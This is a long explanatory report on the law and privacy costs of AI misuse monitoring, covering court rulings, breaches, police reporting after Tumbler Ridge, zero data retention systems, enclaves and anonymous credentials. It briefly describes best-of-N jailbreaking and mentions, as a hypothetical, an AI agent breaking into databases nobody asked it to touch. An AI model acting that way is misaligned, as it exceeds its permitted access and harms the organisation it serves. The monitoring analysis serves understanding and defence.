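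Another lapse would probably have little immediate effect. Companies could still use the older exceptions, although they would lose the promise that courts will dismiss lawsuits. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much under the temporary extensions, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining in. Daniel also wants Congress to update the definitions to cover distillation attacks.

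### Faces in Illinois, keystrokes in California

Illinois and California both regulate biometric data, but they define it differently and give people different rights.

| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Fingerprints, voiceprints, iris or retina scans, scans of hand or face geometry | Physical and behavioural traits used to establish identity |
| Typing rhythm | Not on the list | Named in the definition |
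| Consent before collection | Written release, which can be electronic | Notice, but usually no prior consent from adults |
| General security exception | None | Yes, if the use is reasonably necessary and proportionate |
| Who can enforce it | The people affected | State authorities; individuals can sue only over certain data breaches |

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is a serious obstacle to face scans. Before scanning someone, a company must say in writing what it collects, why, and for how long, and must get the person's release. Victims can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If 40,000 of the service's customers live in Illinois, a negligent identity check could cost it $40 million. Since 2024, a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. Banks and other financial institutions subject to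 federal financial privacy law are exempt.

In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue under this law even if they have suffered no other harm. The case began when an amusement park took a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without the required release. Illinois therefore treats collecting the listed data without permission as a wrong, even if the company never misuses it.

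The Illinois list doesn't include typing templates, but the California Consumer Privacy Act covers them because it names keystroke and walking patterns that contain identifying information. The act applies to businesses above certain size thresholds. Customers can ask such a business to delete their data or limit its use of sensitive data. The business can refuse if it needs the data to detect security incidents or resist fraud, so an attacker can't use the law to force it to erase evidence.

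The California exception somewhat resembles the European test, since the use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate. But in California the service can start building typing templates after giving notice, while in Europe it would probably need each user's explicit consent. A company could also argue that the federal monitoring law overrides state limits on security monitoring, though that argument is much stronger for scanning a network than for storing a million face templates.

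### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, but it restrains only the government. Under the *private search doctrine*, a company that searches its users' files on its own initiative doesn't violate the amendment, even if it then reports what it finds to the police. The amendment does apply if the government has encouraged or taken part in the search so heavily that the company is in effect acting for it.

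Courts have drawn this line in cases about child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, online services must report such material to a national clearing house when they find it, but they do not have to look for it. De Mello Barreto reports that federal appeals courts have upheld this arrangement because it does not require services to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", since companies can choose not to search at all.

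The Fourth Amendment can also apply when the government encourages a private search without ordering it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to give their staff but did not require. The government had removed the legal barriers to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests, and claimed a right to the results. The 2015 monitoring law also removes legal barriers, but companies decide for themselves whether to monitor and what to share, which makes it easier to argue that they are acting on their own behalf.

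Under the same doctrine, the police can usually repeat a company's search without a warrant, but can't go beyond it. Courts disagree about how this applies when only software has examined the files. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched email attachments to known abuse images, but no employee had opened the attachments. The Ninth Circuit held that an officer needed a warrant to open them. The Sixth Circuit had decided a similar case the other way a year earlier, partly because such matching is almost never wrong.

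That reasoning is little help to a defensive AI that judges behaviour. File matching compares a file with a known copy, but Magnet judges behaviour, and nearly all of its flags on the service with one million accounts would be wrong. If nobody at the company had read the flagged conversations, the police would have a weak case for reading them without a warrant.

### Bank records and phone records

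Governments can also require companies to keep records. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks record their customers' identities and transactions, and report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto explains that three features counted in its favour: the government needed legal process to obtain the records, the duty covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

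Two later decisions created the *third-party doctrine*, under which people generally lose their constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. *United States v. Miller* (1976) applied it to bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) to dialled telephone numbers. Read broadly, the doctrine would let the police obtain without a warrant almost anything an online service stores about its users.

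The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned a week of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. It held that the police had carried out a search. Courts have since looked at three factors in deciding whether other digital records deserve the same protection:

- how revealing the information is
- how deep, broad and comprehensive the records are
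- whether the company collects them inescapably and automatically

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After an armed robbery at a credit union in Virginia, the police got a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google first supplied location data for 19 users without their names. The police narrowed the group to nine and then to three, and Google gave them the names of those three, including Okello Chatrie.

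The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data was too limited to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the tracking on. Six of the nine justices found that it was a search, and five joined the main opinion, which rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the police could choose any two hours from a database that constantly tracked hundreds of millions of people, so taking only two hours of data did little to limit their power. It also reasoned that people do not give up their privacy by using the ordinary features of a phone. It compared the location records to emails, photographs and calendars, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them.

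The ruling did not make such requests illegal. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid and, if not, whether prosecutors can still use the evidence. Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning extends. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, the Fourth Amendment scholar Orin Kerr calls the opinion surprising and expansive. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes it as a modest extension of *Carpenter*.

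The Court did not rule on AI conversations in *Chatrie*. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a panel held before the decision, whose members argued that chatbot users can reasonably expect privacy because their conversations are so comprehensive and sensitive. *Chatrie* strengthens that argument. On the other side, Fallon, a lawyer writing about the ruling, points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches. *Kurtz* predates *Chatrie* and is hard to reconcile with the Court's view of ordinary phone use.

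The records a defensive AI collects differ widely under these tests. An hour's tally of failed logins reveals little more than the telephone numbers in *Smith*. A year of stored conversations resembles Google's location database, because it covers everyone and lets an investigator later look back at any person. A typing template is harder to place, because it reveals little about someone's life but can help identify them.

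### The same AI under three operators

A company that runs the defensive AI for its own purposes can use nearly every kind of data on the ladder. It can count failed logins, link accounts by device, build typing profiles and scan messages under a suitable privacy policy. It must get releases from Illinois customers before scanning their faces, and it must give Californians notice. The Fourth Amendment applies only if the government becomes closely involved, and reporting an attacker to the police isn't enough by itself.

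If a federal agency runs the same AI, the Fourth Amendment applies directly. The agency could count failed logins on its own website with little legal difficulty, since users can hardly expect to hide those from the site. It would usually need a warrant to search private messages held by someone else's service. The Privacy Act of 1974 also requires federal agencies to publish a notice about any set of records they retrieve by a person's name or identifier. This requirement would probably cover a collection of typing profiles.

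Wiretap law lets the government intercept an intruder's communications if the system's owner agrees and the interception is relevant to a lawful investigation. This exception would cover a thief who logs in with a stolen password. It would usually not cover an attacker who opened an account in the normal way, because the law's definition of a "computer trespasser" excludes people known to have a contract to use the system. If the 100 attackers are customers, the agency couldn't rely on this exception.

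A company that the government requires to run the AI falls between these cases. If the company only has to report attacks it happens to discover, *Rosenow* suggests that its searches remain private. If it has to scan every user's messages, it is probably acting for the government, and a court would ask whether scanning the messages of 999,900 innocent people without individual suspicion is reasonable. A duty to keep records without handing them over is closer to *Shultz*, but conversations reveal much more than bank transactions do.

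### A proposal for limited monitoring

De Mello Barreto considered how a government could require AI companies to watch for misuse without running into these problems. The commentary appeared in March 2025, more than a year before *Chatrie*. It focuses on catastrophic misuse, such as designing a deadly virus or attacking critical infrastructure. De Mello Barreto sees a need for central reporting because a user banned by one company can move to another company's model.

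Requiring companies only to report what they find is the safest option constitutionally. California's legislature passed such a requirement in SB 1047, which would have given AI developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, but the governor vetoed the bill. De Mello Barreto warns that a duty to report may discourage companies from looking, since they have nothing to report if they find nothing. Meta, for example, reports abuse material it finds on public Facebook pages but can't detect it in encrypted WhatsApp messages. AI companies could similarly limit what they can detect by moving their models onto users' devices or developing ways to compute on encrypted data.

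The warning rests on analogy, and companies have other reasons to look for misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI already monitor for it to protect their services and reputations. But it would be hard to redraft the law to stop companies from choosing not to search, because the abuse-material law stayed constitutional by leaving them that choice. If the government required companies to search, their searches would count as government searches.

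Requiring companies to keep records of everyone's conversations would avoid that gap, but de Mello Barreto considers blanket monitoring constitutionally suspect under *Carpenter*. In 2025, the weakest part of the argument was the third factor, since people choose to type a question into a chatbot. *Chatrie* has since weakened that objection, because Chatrie also chose to turn on location tracking. The constitutional doubt is therefore stronger now than when the commentary appeared, though the Court ruled on police access to records, not on a duty to keep them.

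In De Mello Barreto's alternative, software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, and companies could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk. They would have to delete the collected data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it. The police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, so a conversation flagged for a suspected bioweapon could not lead to a drugs charge. Independent boards would check that the system did not expand, and users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. The commentary presents these as possible safeguards and accepts that courts might not require all of them.

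The use limits and independent boards would do the most to control function creep, because they would still bind the government after it had the data. False alarms would remain a problem, since people planning a catastrophe are probably even rarer than ordinary attackers.

Narrow scanning could also miss attacks spread over several sessions. To catch those, the mandated system would have to link each user's sessions and keep the results longer, which would bring it closer to the blanket record-keeping the proposal is meant to avoid.

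## What happens to data collected for defence?

A service that has lawfully collected passport scans or login histories often stores them for months. Thieves may steal them during that time, and the service or a government may find a new use for them. Users who know the records exist may also become more careful about what they read and write.

### Stolen documents and wiretap records

On 25 September 2025, the chat platform Discord discovered that an intruder had got into its customer service system. In its *Notice of Data Incident*, a letter to the people affected, Discord blamed a compromised device at a vendor and said it had found no evidence of harmful misuse. According to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, the stolen data included photos of government identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to prove their age. The hackers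 claimed to have more than two million photos.

According to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025), Discord considered the hackers' numbers inflated. The support contractor 5CA denied that anyone had broken into its systems. The breach affected only people who had dealt with Discord's support or safety staff, which suggests that the photos leaked from help-desk records. Even if a service secures its verification software well, the copies of photos that users attach to complaints can still leak.

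A second case, in February 2026, was a different sort of failure, though it is often described as the same kind of leak. Researchers found nearly 2,500 files belonging to Persona, which checks identities for several AI companies, open to anyone on a server authorised for US government use. Gioino (2026) reports that the files showed Persona's software compared faces with watchlists and screened people against lists of politically exposed persons, meaning officials and others with public influence. Persona replied that the files came from an isolated test system and exposed no personal data, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). Persona added that no customer used all 269 of its checks and that it worked with no federal agency, although The Rage had described part of the code as apparently designed for such agencies.

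The evidence so far suggests that nobody stole identity documents from Persona. The files matter because they showed that a user who submits her driving licence to prove her age cannot see which other checks the company's software could run on it.

The most damaging theft involved records kept for the police. US law requires phone companies to be able to set up court-ordered wiretaps. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, got into at least nine American phone companies and dozens elsewhere, and in several of them it breached the systems that hold wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). In November 2024 CISA and the FBI confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered requests, and had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in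 government or politics. A foreign intelligence service with a list of wiretaps could learn which of its own agents the police suspect.

Phone companies built those systems for investigators, so the case is only a parallel to defensive monitoring. But security logs attract spies for a similar reason, because they show who connected to what, when and from where. In August 2025 CISA and its partners recommended centralised logging to defend against the same family of hackers. The advice is sound because central logs make an intrusion easier to spot, but they also put valuable records in one place.

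### When collection costs more security than it adds

Roughly, storing data for defence does more harm than good when the expected harm from a leak exceeds the harm the data helps prevent. The harm prevented is the number of attackers stopped multiplied by the harm each would have done. The expected harm from a leak is the chance of a leak multiplied by the number of people whose data is stored and the harm to each of them.

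Suppose the service with one million accounts checks every user's passport. The check stops 50 of the 100 attackers, each of whom would have caused $10,000 of harm a year, so it prevents $500,000 of losses a year. A leak would cost each user an average of $50 in replaced documents and fraud, or $50 million in total. The check lowers overall security if the yearly chance of a leak is above 1 per cent. The table uses a chance of 3 per cent.

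| What the service keeps | People exposed at any time | Expected yearly loss from leaks | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user's passport image, indefinitely | 1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Every user's image, deleted after a week | about 19,000 | about $29,000 | $500,000 |
| Images from the 10,000 users of one risky tool | 10,000 | $15,000 | $500,000 |

The second row assumes that the million checks are spread evenly over a year, and the third assumes that all 100 attackers want the risky tool. The dollar amounts are invented, but the result depends mostly on how many people's documents are stored. Quick deletion helps less if a thief stays inside the system for months and copies each new image as it arrives.

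If passkeys would have kept out 45 of the 50 anyway, the passport check prevents only $50,000 of losses, and even a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak cancels that out. A company that does this calculation honestly may still collect too much data, because most of the harm from a stolen passport falls on its owner.

### From a safety filter to a police report

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Ann O'Leary, the company's head of global policy, described how this happened in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O’Leary (2026), in *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*). An automated system detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed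 the account but did not report it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

OpenAI's threshold for alerting police at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge whether staff applied it correctly. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

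The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before staff could treat the danger as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the account if it found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger the automated system.

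Many people concluded that OpenAI should have called the police. Its staff had read the conversations and thought them serious enough for a ban, which protects the service but not the people in the user's town. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police, an apology that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called "grossly insufficient" (DW). Eby wants a clear legal threshold so that companies know when they must report and are protected from privacy complaints when they do (paNOW).

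In a later case in Florida, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a gym car park. OpenAI's reviewers alerted the FBI, which led to his arrest by local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he boasted of, so it is unclear how close he was to acting, but few people would want a company to keep quiet about such messages.

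The Canadian law professor Michael Geist drew the opposite lesson from Tumbler Ridge. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), he accepts that reporting to the police would have been better in hindsight, but thinks a company should be judged on whether it followed a sound process. He argues that lower thresholds for reporting would lead police to investigate innocent users and encourage companies to watch everyone more closely. Lower thresholds would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because email and cloud storage companies hold just as much of what people write.

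The low base rate of real threats supports Geist's worry. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a killing, and the provider reports 40 of those. If it also wrongly reports one innocent user in 100,000, the police will receive about 5,000 mistaken reports, or 125 for every correct one. A mistaken report can do far more harm than an extra login step, since it may bring armed officers to someone's door.

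OpenAI seems to be reporting far fewer people than that. It made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The count also can't show how many referrals were right. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

The Canadian government has so far chosen an approach closer to Geist's proposal than to Eby's. Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in October, would require operators to describe any procedures they have for alerting the police and publish how often they use them (McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*). A new commission could also issue guidance on when to contact the police (GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*).

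The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that chatbot companies will treat the disclosure rule as encouragement to report more, and that the police will receive private chats they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. The government's review of the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. The prediction is plausible because companies would not want to publish a low number of reports in a year when another shooting occurs.

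British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, and the province's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents about its dealings with the shooter. OpenAI is challenging that order in court (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). The record of the conversations began as a check on rule-breaking. Within about 16 months, it has become a possible police lead, evidence in a lawsuit and the subject of a privacy investigation.

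Governments also ask for users' data. The table shows how many requests OpenAI received, according to its reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026.

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account records without content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

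Requests for records and for content each grew about elevenfold in 18 months. The growth shows that investigators have learned to seek data from ChatGPT, but it doesn't prove that police are more interested in the average user, because ChatGPT also gained many users in that time.

### Advertising and the hunt for leaks

Companies have also reused security data for purposes that have little to do with safety. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, and more than 140 million people supplied them between 2013 and 2019. The company also used the details to target advertisements. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle the US government's charges.

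Even a simple login counter can hold network addresses, and such records can be used against individuals. In December 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, admitted that staff investigating leaks had obtained the network addresses of at least two journalists who wrote about the company. The staff wanted to know whether the journalists had been near any ByteDance employees, who might have been their sources. The search failed, and ByteDance dismissed four people over it.

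### What people stop reading

People may avoid lawful activities because they think someone is watching. Lawyers call this a *chilling effect*. It is hard to measure because a researcher has to count things people didn't do.

In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published the best-known attempt to measure whether surveillance deters people from reading about sensitive subjects. He compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance became news. Views fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. They had been rising before June 2013 and kept declining afterwards, and other groups of articles showed no similar change.

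The study can't establish that fear caused the whole drop. Interest in terrorism follows the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing two months before the revelations may have made earlier traffic unusually high. Wikipedia's page counts at the time also left out mobile readers, whose numbers were growing. The comparison articles make these explanations less convincing, but they can't rule out a change in interest specific to terrorism.

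The readers Penney studied were also reacting to heavy publicity about government surveillance. People who don't know that a service records their typing can't react to it, so a hidden defence may cause little chilling until it becomes public. Visible checks can have an immediate effect. The Rage reports that when Discord moved towards wider identity checks in early 2026, many communities announced that they were leaving for other platforms. Discord then dropped its plan to use the vendor Persona. Some of those communities may not have left, though, and the people who did may have objected to the vendor more than to the checks.

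Fear of being monitored could have more personal consequences for chatbot users than for encyclopedia readers. Someone with violent thoughts may not mention them if they expect to be reported to the police, and the chatbot then can't direct that person to help. This is a reason to keep the threshold for reporting high and to tell users what it is.

### Whether limits hold

A defender could answer these concerns by promising to delete data quickly and use it only for security. Once a passport image is deleted, thieves can't steal it and the police can't demand it. Publishing these limits may also reassure users, if they believe them.

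Companies have a mixed record of keeping such promises. Twitter misused its users' phone numbers while under a 2011 government privacy order, which didn't prevent the misuse but did help the government punish it. OpenAI turned down many requests in late 2025 and released data in only one of ten emergencies. But it disclosed content in 62 of the 75 cases where governments asked for it, which is roughly what one would expect of a company that obeys valid court orders.

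Legal duties to protect stored data can be short-lived as well. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the US communications regulator ruled that the wiretap law also requires phone companies to secure their systems. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, urged it to keep the ruling, but the regulator withdrew it that November.

Courts can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. The order applied to new conversations until late September. It didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

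Strict deletion also has drawbacks for defenders. If OpenAI had erased everything about the banned account, it would have had less information to give the police after the shooting and would have found it harder to recognise the second account.

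## Can a defender link users' actions without reading their data or knowing their names?

A defender who deletes every record immediately can't notice a pattern that takes weeks to form. But someone else can hold the records, and software can search them without showing them to the defender's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI built systems like this in 2026, after customers objected to losing zero data retention. Cryptographers have also designed ways for a service to limit or block users without ever learning their names.

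### The dispute over zero data retention

Until June 2026, some business customers could use Anthropic's best models under zero data retention. Even for those customers, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers, which score messages for signs of misuse.

On 9 June Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One reason was *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A small group of approved staff could read conversations that automated systems flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

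Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from early September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests while the customer keeps the data. OpenAI previewed it on 19 August, and Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September.

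| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company hosting the model | The customer, or OpenAI in a second version | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
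| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | The type and severity of an alert | No conversations, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Who reviews flags | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, while OpenAI decides on penalties | The customer |
| Who gets no new protection | Consumer users, whose data Anthropic already kept | Consumer ChatGPT users | Consumer Claude users |

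Both systems have now reached customers. OpenAI's phased rollout began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an analysis by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's data terms list the system as an option and refer to the technical white paper the company had promised. Anthropic's system arrived two months later. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and Pogorelec (2026) describes the product as a public beta in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

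The two launches show that a provider can run this kind of monitoring without keeping the text, but neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate.

While Anthropic was building the new system, it also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention from September. This left a gap of about 12 weeks in its monitoring, when it did not have the stored data from these customers that it had called necessary. These customers were probably less risky than average, but the exception suggests that a provider can sometimes link only the actions of the users it trusts least.

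### What the customer's copy can and cannot do

Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems seem to use different rules for what to store. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that analyses a rolling window of traffic. According to Convective, OpenAI's system saves a conversation only if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. It then encrypts the prompt and answer and holds them in the customer's storage for 30 days, while OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is.

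Sampling could miss the attacks that linking is supposed to catch. Suppose an attack takes 50 requests, each too harmless-looking for the classifier to refer, and the system samples 1 per cent of traffic. The chance that it stores at least two of the 50 is about 9 per cent. Sampling 10 per cent raises the chance to 97 per cent, but the customer would have to store a tenth of everything its staff write. OpenAI could reduce this trade-off by having the classifier refer mildly suspicious requests that it would never block.

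Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief has stolen an employee's login or an AI agent has started breaking into databases nobody asked it to touch. When Anthropic's system detects such a pattern, it writes a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can compare the report with its own logs.

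The arrangement works badly when the customer is the attacker, because the flag then warns the attacker. OpenAI receives the type and severity of each alert, so it can still restrict the account. Anthropic said its flags go directly to the customer, but didn't specify whether Anthropic also gets a copy. Both companies offer their systems only to organisations they consider eligible, so some of the protection comes from knowing who the customer is.

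Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that regulated firms now have to use their own staff to review alerts. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who argues that zero data retention has moved the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

With this change, an AI company's staff can no longer read an employee's conversations, but the employer may now hold up to 30 days of them and often has more reason to read them than the AI company does.

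The promise also has exceptions. Both versions of OpenAI's system keep images that may show child sexual abuse, so that staff can review and report them. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer on specific models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag.

Ordinary consumers get none of these protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that zero data retention never applied to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT. The service with one million accounts is much more like ChatGPT than like a service a bank buys under a private contract. Most of its users have no cloud storage of their own, and the service can't rely on the 100 attackers to review their own flags.

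### Hardware enclaves

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between keeping data from a company's employees and keeping it from the company's systems. Software has to decrypt a conversation somewhere to search it for an attack. A customer who can't inspect that software has to trust the provider's description of it.

A *hardware enclave* can replace part of that trust. It is a protected area of a computer where the processor encrypts the memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read what a program is doing. A monitor could use one as follows:

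1. The provider shows the monitor's code to the customer or to an outside auditor.
2. The enclave loads the code, and the processor calculates a *hash* of it, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The processor signs the hash with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. This step is called *remote attestation*.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved code.
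5. If they match, the customer's computer sends the enclave the key to the stored conversations.
6. The monitor decrypts the conversations, looks for an attack across them, and releases only an alert.

The OpenAI and Anthropic announcements don't mention enclaves, but OpenAI is interested in them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that encryption and remote attestation give stronger guarantees than a written policy can. The talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because any change to the monitor changes its hash, so someone has to approve the new code before customers release their keys. A provider trying to stop a new attack may not want to wait for that approval.

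Enclaves hide what users write, but the provider may still learn who is writing from payments, network addresses or the timing of requests. OpenPCC, an open standard for confidential AI computing, therefore combines protected hardware with a scheme for keeping users anonymous, according to its developers' article for the Cloud Security Alliance.

Researchers have broken enclaves several times. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted the keys that Intel's enclaves used for attestation. In October 2025 another team demonstrated TEE.fail, which recovered attestation keys from recent Intel machines by using equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. With such a key, a dishonest operator can make an ordinary computer pass as an enclave and read everything customers send it.

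TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, which a cloud company has but a remote hacker does not. Enclaves therefore protect better against a curious employee than against an operator determined to cheat.

Running a monitor inside an enclave also doesn't make it more accurate. Magnet would make the same mistakes there and keep the same profiles, but staff could not browse them.

### A hundred tokens a day

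A service can limit how much each person does without linking that person's requests. Suppose it gives every user 100 digital tokens a day and requires one for each request. If it recorded which tokens it gave to whom, it could trace every request to an account. A *blind signature* prevents this by letting the service sign a token without seeing it.

In a small version of the arithmetic, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Every result is the remainder after division by 33.

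1. The user's device picks a token, 4, and a random secret, 8. It calculates 4 × 8³ = 2,048 and sends the issuer the remainder, 2.
2. The issuer checks that the user has tokens left today and signs by calculating 2⁷ = 128. It sends back the remainder, 29.
3. The device removes its secret by finding the number that gives 29 when multiplied by 8. The answer is 16, because 8 × 16 = 128.
4. To make a request, the device presents 4 and 16. The service checks that 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4, then lists 4 as spent.

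The issuer saw only 2 and 29 when it knew who the user was, and the service sees only 4 and 16 when the user uses the token. Other tokens, combined with other secrets, would also have produced the 2, so comparing the two records doesn't show that they belong to the same user. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and extra steps to guard against forgery.

Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024, uses this principle. It began as a way to spare people on VPNs and similar networks from solving repeated puzzles to prove they were human. Engineers have since drafted versions in which a user gets one credential instead of 100 tokens. For each request, the device combines its secret with the date and a number from 1 to 100 to produce a tag, and proves that it followed the rules without revealing the secret or the number. On the 101st request that day,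 it has to reuse a number, which produces a tag the service has already received.

On the service in the example, the limit would hold the 100 attackers to 10,000 requests a day between them. A click fraudster who needs 10,000 clicks would take 100 days instead of an afternoon. The limit wouldn't affect someone who needs only 50 requests to build a phishing kit.

How well a per-credential limit works depends largely on how many credentials an attacker can get. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic involved 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts. If each account had its own credential, a limit of 100 exchanges a day per credential would have let the campaigns finish in about a week. With only 100 credentials, they would have taken 1,600 days.

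Tokens also leave some ways to trace users. The issuer knows who collected them and when, so a token spent seconds after it was collected may be easy to match to its user. Network addresses can connect requests too, as can the writing itself if language models can recognise an author. Honest users who need only 20 requests a day may also sell their other 80 tokens.

### Blocking someone whose name nobody knows

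A daily limit slows an abuser but doesn't keep them out. In 2007 Patrick Tsang and colleagues published a credential that can keep an abuser out without revealing their name. An issuer certifies a secret number, *x*, on each user's device. On every visit the device picks a fresh random number, *b*, and leaves a ticket containing *b* and *b*ˣ, calculated with remainders as before. Nobody can feasibly work out *x* from a ticket, or tell whether two tickets came from the same user.

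If a visit turns out to be abusive, the service adds its ticket to a blacklist. Each later visitor must prove, without revealing *x*, that their secret didn't produce any ticket on the list. Everyone except the abuser can do this. Each proof takes more work as the list grows, which would be manageable for 100 attackers but heavy for a service that bans millions.

The difficulty is deciding which visits to blacklist. If the service can't tell that four sessions came from the same person, it can't use Magnet to detect that together they form an attack.

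A 2012 extension by Man Ho Au and colleagues partly solves this problem. The service scores each session, and a returning user proves that their total score is below a limit without revealing which sessions were theirs. The user's device links the sessions, and the service learns only whether the total is acceptable.

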